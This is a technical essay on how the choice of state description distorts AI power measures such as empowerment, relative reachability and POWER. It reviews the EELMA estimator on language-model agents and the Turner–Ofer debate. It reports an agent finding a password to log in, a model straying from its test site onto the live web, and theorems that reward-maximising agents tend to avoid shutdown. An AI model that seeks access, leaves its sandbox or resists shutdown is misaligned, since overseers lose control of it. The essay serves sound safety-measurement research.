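The rate limit example discussed earlier shows the opposite problem. The 4-state model (old or new phone number, accepting or refusing calls) gave wrong predictions, so the repaired model also recorded how many of the hour's 100 calls had been used and how many minutes were left. Suppose the hour has just begun and the analyst counts the states the agent could be in after thirty minutes, which is enough time to make all 100 calls. In the original model, the agent can reach all 4 states, for a score of 2 bits. In the repaired model, it can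 reach 201 (the old number with 0 to 100 calls used, or the new number with 1 to 100), for a score of 7.7 bits. The minutes left add nothing because the agent can't affect the clock, so more than five bits of the new score come from its choice of how many calls to use.

The analyst can get both correct predictions and a sensible score by using the repaired model to predict what happens and the 4-state description to decide which end results count as different. The score is then 2 bits. A score should therefore be published with both the description used for predictions and the one used to distinguish outcomes.

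### Measures that can rise when states merge

The inequality also requires both sides to use the same way of choosing actions, or to take the maximum over all ways. *Effective information*, a measure of how much a system's present state determines its next one, meets neither condition. It sets the system to each of its states equally often, so merging states changes how much weight each original state gets. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with eight states. Seven of them jump at random among themselves, and the eighth always stays put. The measure gives just over half a bit for the eight states and a full bit when the first seven are merged into one.

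The test uses the eighth state one time in eight before the merge and half the time after it, and using it half the time gets the most information through this system. Empowerment would be 1 bit at both scales because it is always calculated with the best choice of how often to use each state. Hoel argues that the merged model explains causation better. Whether or not that is right, merging raises effective information only as far as the channel capacity that the detailed system already had.

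The effective empowerment that Song and colleagues measure has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the agent actually does in each state. Suppose a refund agent pays every customer who has a receipt and refuses everyone else. If the description records whether the customer has a receipt, the state determines the action, so the action adds no information and the score is 0 bits. A coarser description of the starting state that leaves the receipt out raises the score to 1 bit if half the customers have one, because the agent then seems to choose freely between paying and refusing.

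### Random identifiers and modification times

Software constantly adds unrequested details, which can enlarge the reachable set without changing empowerment. Suppose the toy workspace assigns a random four-digit ticket number to the message when the agent sends it. Of the 16 original states, the 8 with a sent message each split into 10,000, so the reachable set grows from 16 to 80,008 states. Empowerment stays at 4 bits because the ticket number adds no information about the agent's actions beyond the fact that it sent the message, which the description already recorded.

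Such identifiers greatly inflate a tally of *visited* states. If an agent only sends the message, once in each of 1,000 fresh copies of the workspace, it ends up in about 950 different states. An agent that varies which files it deletes and sends nothing can end up in at most 8. The tally would rank the first agent as far more versatile.

The result for empowerment assumes that the agent accepts whatever number it gets. If it could cancel the message, read the number and try again, it could repeat this until the number was even. With ten tries it would fail only about once in a thousand, so by aiming for odd or even it could control nearly one extra bit of the description. Salge and colleagues distinguish "open-loop" empowerment, where the agent fixes all its actions in advance, from "closed-loop" empowerment, where it can react to what it sees. Random details don't raise the open-loop score,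 provided the actions that produce them already show up in the description, but they may raise the closed-loop score.

A modification time is similar clutter, but including it can raise the agent's power score because the agent can choose when to write. If the agent saves a file once during a given minute, always with the same contents, and the system records the time to the second, there are 60 possible results. That gives log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, which is more than the agent gets from controlling the three files and the message combined.

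How much of this survives depends on how well the agent controls the timing:

- If the server holds every save in a queue and carries it out at a random second, the time adds nothing.
- If the server adds a random delay of zero to nine seconds, the agent can still aim at seconds 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 without any risk of confusion, which is worth at least 2.6 bits.
- If the clock records nanoseconds and the agent could hit each one exactly, the score would be about 36 bits.

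There is no natural point at which to stop refining the description. Salge and colleagues show that an agent that can set a quantity to any real number and read it back without noise has infinite empowerment. They add that in a simulation without noise, the score can rise to the logarithm of the number of available action sequences, which they call meaningless. The usual remedy is to assume some noise, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does to keep the capacity finite. But the amount of noise then determines which results can be distinguished, so by choosing it the analyst also chooses a resolution.

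### Does dividing by a maximum help?

Scores still depend on the description after they are divided by the largest possible score, which is the logarithm of the number of states. This division hides the disagreement for the untouched workspace, which scores 1 under all four descriptions. After one deletion, the normalised scores are 1.00, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.66, from the coarsest description to the finest.

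The normalised score is in one respect worse than plain empowerment. Refining the outcomes can only raise plain empowerment or leave it unchanged, so a reader who knows that a description is very fine also knows in which direction the score is off. The normalised score falls, rises and falls again as the description gets finer. The top band in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal starts at 0.67. The same workspace, with the same file missing, scores clearly above that line if the model records files and message, and just below it if the model also records their order.

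Relative reachability is an average over all states, so it divides by the number of states. The table uses the undiscounted formula from Krakovna and colleagues to show how the score changes when the model records one more detail about a single file. The other two files and the message are left out because they multiply every count by 8, which cancels out in the division.

| Extra detail about the file | States within reach before deletion | Within reach after | Relative reachability |
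|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Seven versions of its text, which the agent can switch between | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7/8 |
| Seven versions of its text, which the agent cannot change | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1/8 |
| Seven possible notes on why it was deleted, editable later | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1/8 |
| Seven possible notes on why it was deleted, fixed once written | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7/8 |

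In every row the agent deletes the same file and can't get it back. If the description has seven interchangeable versions of the present file and one state for the deleted file, the deletion makes seven of the eight states unreachable. If it has one version of the present file and seven editable variants of the deleted one, only one of the eight becomes unreachable, because the agent can still move among the other seven. With m interchangeable versions of the present file and k editable variants of the deleted one, the score is m/(m + k), so the choice of detail can bring it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

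In the third row, the agent could never reach six of the eight states, with or without the deletion. These states add nothing to the sum but still count in the average, so they make the loss look smaller. If a modeller includes many irrelevant, unreachable states, all of the agent's actions will seem to have little effect.

Krakovna and colleagues raise the possibility of weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which a later section discusses. Splitting states also distorts POWER, but through a different mechanism, which has its own section.

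### When two agents change places

A finer description raises some agents' scores more than others', so a regulator comparing agents can't ignore the choice of description. Suppose agent X can write ten letters in a scratch field that nobody reads, and agent Y can switch administrator rights on or off for five accounts. A description that records each letter gives X 26¹⁰ possible outcomes, or about 47 bits. Y has 2⁵ = 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. X therefore scores far higher than Y on both reachable states and empowerment.

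If the description ignores the field's text, X scores 0 bits and Y still scores 5, which reverses their order. Y also stays just ahead if the description keeps only the first letter of the text, because X then scores 4.7 bits. With the first two letters, X scores 9.4 bits and is ahead again.

Most people would say that Y is the more powerful agent, and would want the description that agrees with them. But they know this because they know what administrator rights are for, and the formulas have no access to that knowledge. (Some pairs of agents keep their order under every description. A later section identifies them.)

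Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same kind of reversal to prove their result about assistants that maximise a person's empowerment. Their assistant can either give a person a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about, or let the person reach any one of four goals. Over three steps, counting whole histories, the board scores 9 bits and the useful option about 3.7, so the assistant picks the board. Counting only the final state gives 6 bits for the board and 2.3 for the useful option, so the assistant still picks the board. But if the description leaves out the switch positions, the board's score drops to zero under either count.

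Neither example depends on very fine descriptions being wrong in general, and two equally fine descriptions can also disagree. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent looks more powerful at 1.5, where it can reach both "1" and "2", than at 1.0, where it can reach only "1", even though the line itself is the same at both places.

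The same thing happens in software whenever a model rounds. If an agent can add or remove 0.2 megabytes and the model records a folder's size to the nearest megabyte, the agent has 1 bit of control when the folder holds 1.5 megabytes and none when it holds 1.0. If the model rounds down instead, the agent has 1 bit at 1.0 megabytes, since removing data changes the recorded size to zero, and none at 1.5. The two rules have equally wide bins but rank the two folder sizes in opposite orders.

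Very fine descriptions can also erase differences between scores. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, wherever the agent is. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful agents see no structure in the world.

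A model that uses an agent's transcript, the finest description available, as the state has this property. Suppose two agents each choose among ten commands, five times in a row. The first has full access to a company's systems. The second has no permissions, and every command it tries fails with the same error. Both can produce 10⁵ different transcripts by choosing different commands, so the agent with no permissions scores as high as the one with full access, at 16.6 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that empowerment over T steps never exceeds T times the logarithm of the number of actions, so 16.6 bits is the highest possible score here.

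### Keystrokes, API calls and the length of a step

The scores also depend on how long a step lasts, which a description of states doesn't specify. Suppose two agents fill in the same ten-letter field, one by typing on a keyboard in ten steps and the other by making a single API call that contains the whole text. Empowerment treats a sequence of actions as one large action, so both agents score 47 bits, as long as the analyst allows ten steps to the first and one to the second.

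The comparison goes wrong when the analyst allows both agents ten steps, because the API agent could then fill ten different fields, which is worth 470 bits. The difference might be real, since an API agent that can fill ten fields in the time the other takes to type ten letters has more control per minute. But a designer can also create the difference by bundling keystrokes and calling each bundle an action. An analyst can avoid this by giving the horizon in seconds or by defining it as the completion of a named piece of work.

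Even with a fixed kind of step, the number of steps changes which situations score well. Salge and colleagues show this for a 10-by-10 maze, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. With one step, the agent has at most five outcomes, and the score depends only on the walls right beside it. With five steps, the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts, so scores run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, and well-connected squares score highest. With a hundred steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

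When the description of the toy workspace records only whether the folder is empty, losing two of the three files raises the agent's one-step power score. The score is 0 bits with three or two files left and 1 bit with one file left, because only then can the agent decide in one step whether the folder will be empty. With a horizon of three or more steps, the score is 1 bit in all three cases.

Relative reachability has no fixed horizon, but its discount applies to every step. Suppose the discount is 0.99, as before, and an agent moves a file to another folder. Moving it back takes one API call in a coarse model and forty keystrokes in a finer one, so the original state has a reachability of 0.99 in the API-call model and 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, in the keystroke model. The move is reversible in both, yet it appears to remove a third of the original state's reachability when steps are keystrokes.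 An analyst can correct for this by raising the discount to about 0.99975 per keystroke, but only after deciding that forty keystrokes and one call should count as the same amount of time.

The length of a step can also change the ranking of agents X and Y, even when the description records every letter in the scratch field. Suppose one of the five accounts belongs to Y, one action can set the rights on all five, and administrators can write in the field. If each action is an API call and the horizon is one call, X leads by 47 bits to 5. With two calls, Y can make itself an administrator and then write anything in the field, so it leads by about 51 bits to 47. If each action is a keystroke and the horizon is ten, Y must use the first to make itself an administrator and can then type only nine letters, so X leads by 47 bits to about 46, but an eleventh keystroke puts Y ahead again.

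## What happened when empowerment was measured on language-model agents?

Nobody can list in advance all the states a language-model agent might face, because almost everything it receives is text and much of that text is new. In 2025, Song and colleagues introduced EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which estimates empowerment from logs of what agents read and did (an extended version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026). They tested it on two text games, a set of mock websites and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The scores often rose with the agents' task success. In two cases where they didn't, EELMA had raised agents' scores for differences that hardly mattered.

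### From logged text to bits

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual choices instead of the best possible way of choosing. It also looks at one action at a time:

Effective empowerment = the average, over logged steps, of I(a ; s* | s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent took, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. Shorter gaps are more likely, because each additional step multiplies the probability by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, which Song and colleagues used to calculate the highest possible scores in the games, the average gap is about ten steps.

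Web pages seldom repeat word for word, even when the situation is the same, so an analyst can't calculate empowerment by counting how often each action in each state led to each later state. EELMA instead uses a text encoder, a pretrained network that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding). It then trains further networks on two matching tasks. In the first, the networks receive a current state and a batch of possible futures, and have to give the highest score to the one that really followed. The other futures come from different runs. The second task is the same except that the networks also receive the agent's action.

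This "contrastive" training has a useful property. Apart from a constant, the best possible scores are:

Score from state alone = log P(s* | s) − log P(s*)

Score from state and action = log P(s* | s, a) − log P(s*)

Subtracting one from the other cancels P(s*), the overall frequency of that future, and leaves the logarithm of P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s). Its average is the mutual information between action and future.

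Suppose an agent on a login page clicks "help" half the time and "register" the other half, and each link always opens its own page. The help page makes up a tenth of all future states in the logs. When the agent clicks "help", the score from the state alone is log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.3 bits, and the score from the state and action is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. The difference is 1 bit because the agent chooses evenly between two results.

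### What the encoder counts as the same

The encoder is a state description. If it gives two texts the same embedding, EELMA's score can't reflect the agent's ability to bring about one rather than the other. A file-system tester has rules that list what to ignore, but the encoder has no such list. Its embeddings can be more or less similar, and training adjusts part of the encoder to suit the matching tasks.

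In those tasks, a random difference in wording doesn't help the networks match an action with its future, so they can learn to ignore it. They do benefit from any difference that reveals which action the agent took, even if it is unimportant. EELMA will therefore probably handle paraphrases well and trivial consequences of the agent's actions badly.

Song and colleagues tested paraphrases in their two games, where they could work out the true scores by counting. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid of boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks among three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. A small language model reworded every observation, so that rods became pegs or towers and an empty rod became "vacant" or "barren". The table gives the root-mean-square error in a single state's score, in bits.

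| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, original wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Counting each string as a state, reworded | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, reworded | 0.048 | 0.127 |

Counting strings can make the score too low or too high. If a starting text occurs only once, the log contains a single action for it, so the agent appears to have had no choice and its score is 0 bits. If the starting text recurs but every later text is unique, each later text identifies the action that came before it, so even actions that change nothing raise the score. The first error seems to have had the larger effect here, because counting strings lowered the average score from 0.134 bits to 0.011 in Gridworld and from 0.295 to 0.082 in Tower of Hanoi.

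The Hanoi result is weaker than it looks in the table. An appendix gives EELMA's average score for the reworded puzzle as 0.025 bits, which is further from the true value of 0.295 than the result of counting strings. That average is 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a root-mean-square error of 0.127, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average unless the two figures weight the states differently. The ICML version acknowledges that EELMA handles rewording only partially. Gridworld was also an easy test, because the rewording had to leave the coordinates unchanged.

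Accuracy depended on the encoder. On reworded Gridworld, three popular encoders gave errors of 0.054, 0.045 and 0.034 bits, and the smallest encoder did best. How the encoder was trained mattered more. Without further training, the first encoder's error was 0.107 bits, about four fifths of the average true score. Training a small number of added parameters roughly halved that error, but retraining the last two layers or the whole encoder made the training collapse. Song and colleagues could measure these errors because they knew the true scores for Gridworld. An analyst can't easily tell which encoder is most accurate on a real website, where nobody knows the true scores.

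### Scores in the games

With the original wording, the scores mostly behaved as hoped. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered agents' scores from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, the agents' scores fell further below the theoretical maximum, and so did their rewards.

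These results depend on leaving the agent's goal out of the state. Each run had a random goal, but the recorded state listed only the positions of the agent and boxes, or of the disks. An agent that pursued different goals from the same position therefore seemed to choose freely. If the state had included the goal, an agent that always made the single best move would have scored 0 bits, like the refund agent whose customers' receipts were on record. So a high score in these games partly reflects how well an agent's moves follow the omitted goals.

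Song and colleagues also adapt a proof that average reward can't fall below a level set by empowerment. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over the model's states, that the agent has some chance of reaching every state, and that it chooses better actions more often, following a particular formula. An even spread over web pages differs from an even spread over database records, so the guarantee also depends on the state description.

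### Scores on websites

WebArena's mock websites provided a more realistic test. Agents received a simplified version of each page and could click, type or go to an address. Song and colleagues compared estimated empowerment with discounted reward, which gives an agent less credit the more steps it takes to finish a task. The table shows reward, followed by empowerment in bits, for three of the models. The correlations are calculated from these figures.

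| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.032; 0.417 | 0.063; 0.508 | 0.035; 0.383 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Reddit | 0.015; 0.421 | 0.054; 0.710 | 0.032; 0.387 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.046; 0.356 | 0.069; 0.455 | 0.060; 0.362 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Shopping | 0.070; 0.496 | 0.066; 0.688 | 0.059; 0.553 | −0.11 | −0.5 |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 for the first three sites and no relationship for Shopping. They use the usual symbol for a rank correlation, but their figures match the linear correlations. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be ±0.5 or ±1. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had a lower empowerment score.

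With only three points, unrelated, normally distributed data would give a linear correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, between 22% and 38% of the time. The gap between the two lower empowerment scores is also within the noise on every site except GitLab. On Reddit, for example, three training runs of EELMA gave GPT-4o-mini scores of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.37 bits, a wider range than the gap between its average and o3's. Each run adjusts the encoder separately, so part of this spread may come from small changes in the state description.

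The correlation also depends on the choice of reward. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3 took more steps. Comparing empowerment with plain success rates lowers the rank correlation for Reddit from 0.5 to −0.5.

Song and colleagues suggest that many Shopping tasks require reasoning about prices, which may limit an agent no matter how well it navigates the site. That could be right, since estimated empowerment on Shopping was already fairly high.

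The ICML version adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, and finds a rank correlation of 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and site. For τ-bench, the correlation is 0.71 across six combinations of three Qwen2.5 sizes and two kinds of customer service. Both correlations are higher than those for five simpler measures, such as the variety of states visited or the length of the run. But neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.50 with 16 points or 0.89 with six. Pooling also assumes that a bit on one site is comparable with a bit on another, though the sites' pages may vary by different amounts.

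The prompt that a WebArena agent receives at each step also includes its previous action. Treating the whole prompt as the state would cause the same problem as using transcripts, because varied actions would raise the empowerment score even if every click failed.

### Logging in

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from the Shopping Admin site and put the username and password on a page the agent had to find. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step. It failed on all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182.

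Averaged by run, estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits for typing a valid username or password and −0.094 bits for typing an invalid one. The difference was statistically significant, and EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered. Song and colleagues therefore suggest using EELMA to screen for power-seeking behaviour without a list of behaviours to look for.

Counted by entry, invalid passwords averaged −0.152 bits. True information can't be negative, so this estimate is off by at least 0.152 bits. Valid passwords averaged only 0.210 bits. Valid usernames scored higher, at 0.448 bits, although a username without its password doesn't give access.

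A bigger problem with using the score as an alarm is that expected actions score almost nothing, because the score measures how much an action changes the forecast of what comes next. An action that an agent takes with probability p can score at most log₂(1/p) bits. In the logs, 244 of 509 password entries were valid, so a valid entry could score at most about 1.06 bits if the odds were the same each time. If an agent typed the right password 99 times out of 100, each correct entry could score no more than about 0.01 bits, so the alarm would be weaker for agents that break into accounts more reliably.

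### When wandering off raises the score

Qwen2.5-32B got a higher empowerment score on the mock Reddit forum than its performance would suggest because it kept leaving the site. It went to outside addresses in 43 of its 106 runs (about 40%), more than twice the rate of any other model. It made 130 visits to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help site and 49 to blank pages. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model confusing the mock forum with the real Reddit.

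The encoder represented all these pages as new, and which ones appeared depended on the agent's actions. If the state description had recorded only the mock forum's database, these visits would have added nothing to the agent's score. This is an inference, since Song and colleagues report no such score. Reading a thread or looking up a price would also add nothing, and some WebArena tasks require only that.

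The higher score was misleading as a forecast of success on forum tasks, but it was arguably correct as a warning, because an agent that leaves its test environment for a live site may be able to affect real people. A monitor could treat every outside page as a single state, "outside the test site". The score would then reflect whether the agent left, but not the variety of pages it saw afterwards.

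### When errors raise the score

In τ-bench's retail tasks, the weaker models had higher empowerment scores. Song and colleagues found that these models made more varied invalid calls, which produced varied error messages. An error message contains a lot of information about the call that caused it, so training rewards the networks for distinguishing between messages.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves the same possibility in a much simpler setting, where an agent's m yes-or-no choices set a variable unrelated to its target. The agent has m bits of empowerment over that variable, but its whole record contains no information about the target.

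This paragraph is an inference from the design of *τ-bench*, not a measured result. *τ-bench* defines the state as the contents of the database and treats an error such as "payment not found" as an observation. Of the 15 retail tools, 7 can write to the database. A rejected call does not change the database.

Suppose a weak agent chooses evenly among eight calls that all fail with different messages, while a better agent chooses evenly between returning an item and exchanging it. If every distinct text counts as a state, the weak agent scores 3 bits and the better agent scores 1. If only the contents of the database count, the weak agent's score drops to 0 bits while the better agent's stays at 1, so their ranking reverses.

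Describing the state by database contents would also have drawbacks. Snooping and false answers wouldn't affect the score, and the score wouldn't distinguish skill from damage. The retail database holds 1,000 orders. If all of them could be cancelled, an agent that cancelled one at random could score up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while an agent that correctly cancelled one of two orders would score 1 bit.

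The customer's request raises the same problem as the goals in the games. If the starting state includes the request, a competent agent's score falls towards zero, so an analyst who wants to reward competence would have to leave it out.

The number of error messages also depends on the software around the model. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), τ-bench has one set-up that ends the run after a badly formatted tool call and another that lets the agent continue. The same model could collect more error messages in the second set-up, which could raise a text-based score.

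Success on τ-bench is a poor standard for judging empowerment. The benchmark compares databases, so an agent can pass some tasks by changing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Song and colleagues' models passed 3–7% of the retail tasks and 28–34% of the airline tasks, so an agent with no empowerment would have outscored all of them on the airline tasks.

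All the models in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026, and they were already falling behind by August 2025. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), o3 completed 20% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1, released four months later, completed 54%. Newer models probably make fewer invalid calls, which would reduce the error-message problem. They are probably also more consistent, but consistent behaviour does little to raise effective empowerment.

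### Replications and rivals

Nobody seems to have published a replication of EELMA by early December 2026. Other estimators have appeared, mostly from research on training agents.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) defines "potential empowerment" as the maximum information that an agent's choice of skill can carry about future states, where a skill is a way of behaving. An agent that always types the right password could still score well, because it could have behaved differently. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also uses skills. It compares its estimator with three others that measure nearly the same quantity as EELMA, the information shared by a single logged action and a later state. All of these methods measure information about future states, so someone still has to choose which future states count as different.

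Asking a language model for the score directly is much simpler. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and a summary of what happened in each state, and its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But they had asked it to score from 0 to 10, while the true scores were fractions of a bit, so the comparison does little to show whether the model ranked the states correctly.

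In related work, Ellis, Myers and colleagues train assistants to increase the user's empowerment (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). *Learning to Choose* (2026) measures empowerment in a chain of agents that pass their results along, and treats a low score as a sign that something went wrong between them. The score could also be low because the description of the results was too coarse to capture what an agent changed.

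Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, learn a different kind of state description. Like EELMA, they turn actions and observations into embeddings, but they then train a network on runs labelled as successes or failures to place runs of the same task close together if they are heading for the same result. Given some labelled runs of a new task, the network compares each further run with the average success and the average failure. In tests with three models on three benchmarks, it rated a random success above a random failure 78% to 95% of the time.

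A description like this might solve the error-message problem, because different messages that all lead to failure should end up close together. But it would rely on labels marking which runs succeeded, and Song and colleagues chose empowerment partly to avoid defining success. The learned description also worked on new tasks and new models from a familiar benchmark, but did no better than an untrained network on an unfamiliar one.

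## Is the choice of states in POWER subjective?

In the *τ-bench* experiments, varied error messages raised weak agents' EELMA scores because each message counted as a different outcome. POWER, the average best value over many reward functions, has a similar weakness. In its usual form, every state gets its own random reward, so an option that the model splits into many states has many chances to include a high reward. Turner's forum post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021; MDP stands for Markov decision process) argues that the modeller has no real choice of states, because the agent's design and its environment fix them. Two commenters, Ofer and Adam Shimi, were unconvinced, for different reasons.

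### Splitting an end state

Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on. Shutdown is a single permanent state, and staying on lets the agent settle in any of four others. As in the toy workspace, rewards are independent and uniform, and the discount is near 1. All five end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice for 1/5 of reward functions. If an agent can choose among k end states, its POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 4/5 for staying on and 1/2 for shutdown.

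If the model also records which of 16 closing notes the agent leaves when it shuts down, shutdown makes up 16 of the 20 end states, though the agent's abilities haven't changed. The table shows the effect. Staying on has a POWER of 0.80 in every row.

| How the model describes shutdown | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best | POWER of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 20% | 0.50 |
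| 16 states, and the agent picks one | 80% | 0.94 |
| 16 states, and chance picks one | about 7% | 0.50 |
| 16 states that always share one reward | 20% | 0.50 |

If the agent picks the note, shutdown changes from the worse option to the better one for most reward functions. If chance picks the note, the agent can expect only the average of 16 rewards, which is usually close to 0.5 and seldom beats the best of four. A random ticket number therefore does not increase POWER or empowerment, although it still changes how often shutdown is best.

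In their theorems about POWER, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each option. They don't assume uniform rewards. One result is that an agent maximising its average reward tends not to end up in any given end state if it could settle elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown because models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself.

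Counting reassignments is just as sensitive to splitting. Take a reward function that gives 1 in one end state and 0 in the rest. In the original model it has five versions, one of which favours shutdown. After the split it has 20, and 16 of them favour shutdown. The theorem still holds for each of the 16 shutdown states individually. But under a companion theorem, such agents tend to end up in larger sets of end states, and the shutdown states together now form the larger set.

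A split like this can arise naturally. In the toy workspace, an agent can choose what condition to leave the workspace in before it stops. If the model also records whether the agent is on or off, there are 32 end states, and the agent is off in half of them. Ending up off is then best for half of all reward functions, but shutting down *immediately* is best for only 1/32 of them, because the agent has to leave everything as it found it.

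### A blog that nobody reads

Ofer took splitting much further, with the example of a student who writes about every action on a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog in its states, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram of states and actions becomes a tree that branches the same number of ways at every point, and Ofer concludes that every state in it has the same POWER.

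This is right if the tree is infinite. The tree ahead of the agent is the same whatever it has done so far, so an average over independent random rewards is also the same. But Turner and colleagues define POWER only for a finite set of states, so the log must end. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions four times and the log then ends, leaving 16 possible end states. With a discount near 1, the agent's POWER is 16/17 at the start, 8/9 after one action, then 4/5, 2/3 and finally 1/2. In a finite tree, only states at the same depth have the same POWER.

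The correction does little to fix the measure. Any two actions available at the same moment lead to states at the same depth, so those states get equal POWER scores, even if one action deletes a company's database and the other does nothing.

The argument holds only if the branches match, meaning that the log distinguishes all actions from one another and no action leaves the agent with fewer choices than another. The number of choices can shrink if it shrinks equally on every branch, as it does when the toy workspace keeps a log. In the comments, Ofer accepts that the argument doesn't apply where the agent can lose its influence over the environment. For example, if shutting down stops the log, that branch of the tree ends early while the others keep growing.

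### Does the agent's design settle the matter?

Turner's main example is the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost ends the game. Turner argues that whoever builds the agent chooses how to encode what it observes and which actions it can send, and the game's code determines what each action does. If the agent observes the screen, anyone can check how many different game-over screens there are. A critic who said that the game-over screen is secretly "5 googolplex" different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would therefore be making a factual claim, and a false one. Turner accepts that if the encoding did distinguish that many game-over screens, most reward functions would make it best to die immediately.

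This rules out distinctions that a critic has only imagined, but not a log that is among the agent's observations, because such a log passes Turner's test.

The reply also assumes that the agent's observations are Markov, which single tool results usually aren't. The whole transcript is Markov, but transcripts form a tree, so for a language-model agent, Turner's test can lead to the kind of description Ofer objected to.

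Ofer proposed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including anything it writes after the customer has closed the browser window. Turner agreed that POWER can't distinguish between the chatbot's options in this model and saw no problem, since nothing the chatbot writes can expand or restrict its ability to write more. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer and gain control over resources. Turner replied that the model should then include those resources, and POWER would change accordingly. This is sensible advice, but it lets the analyst add things that the chatbot's own encoding leaves out.

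Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but thought the reply had only moved the choice of states to the interface. Someone could build a Pac-Man agent that recognises just three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and surviving. Each direction then leads to a single end state, so avoiding the ghost no longer gains the agent any POWER.

Shimi thought that two practical constraints limit the choice of states. An agent needs enough states to play well, which rules out the three-state game, and people need a model simple enough to use, which rules out the blog. Shimi expected encodings that meet both constraints to give the same answers to most questions about power, even if no single encoding is correct.

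Turner answered that the prediction has no subjective part once one has considered, in order, the environment, the encodings that developers might supply, a distribution over reward functions for each encoding, and what the theory predicts in each case. Turner found it plausible that different encodings would give much the same predictions, but said the post wasn't making that further claim.

Turner is right that the encoding of an existing agent is a fact, and anyone with access to the code can look it up. But the encoding varies from one agent to the next, which is a problem for an evaluator who compares agents. Suppose two agents can do exactly the same things in the same account, and each must give one of 16 reasons when it ends its session. The first agent then sees only "session closed", while the second sees a closing page that repeats the reason. If each agent also has four other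 states it can stay in, ending the session is best for 1/5 of reward functions over the first agent's states and 4/5 over the second's.

Turner's post also ties the number of states to what a reward function can distinguish. In a video game this usually matches what the agent can observe, but in software the two often differ. On Unix-like systems, a program that stops itself passes a number from 0 to 255 to the program that started it. The stopped agent never observes this number, but the other program could base a reward on it. Shutdown is therefore one state if we count what the agent can observe, and 256 if we count what a reward function can distinguish. If the agent has four ways of staying on, shutdown is best for 20% of reward functions under the first count and 98% under the second. In *τ-bench*, what the grader compares also differs from what the agent sees.

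### Rewards that ignore the log

Later in the comments, Turner focused on the rewards instead of the states. This approach draws reward functions over the states of the model without a log, then extends each one to the larger model by giving the same reward to all states that differ only in the log. These reward functions rank the agent's options exactly as they did in the smaller model. The last row of the table shows the result for the shutdown example, where shutdown is best for 20% of reward functions even though it consists of 16 states.

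The old result disappears only if someone draws new, independent rewards over the logged states. Most of the resulting goals depend heavily on what the log contains. Turner considers these goals unrepresentative, because the goals people might want to give an agent generally have far more structure.

An analyst might reasonably expect some of each. If a fraction q of reward functions ignore the closing note and the rest treat each note independently, shutdown is best for this share of them:

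q × 1/5 + (1 − q) × 4/5

The share is below one half only if q is above one half, so the answer in this example depends on whether most of the goals under consideration ignore the note. The formula for POWER does not determine q.

Ofer asked why a log should get special treatment. If a security camera films the agent's room and the video is part of the state, the video records the agent's actions much as a log would, and it is an ordinary object in the world. Turner replied that destroying the agent would end its influence over the video, while Ofer's log, which he called supernatural, would go on recording the agent's actions. The log would keep growing because the agent in a Markov decision process formally picks an action at every step, even after shutdown, when the choice makes no difference.

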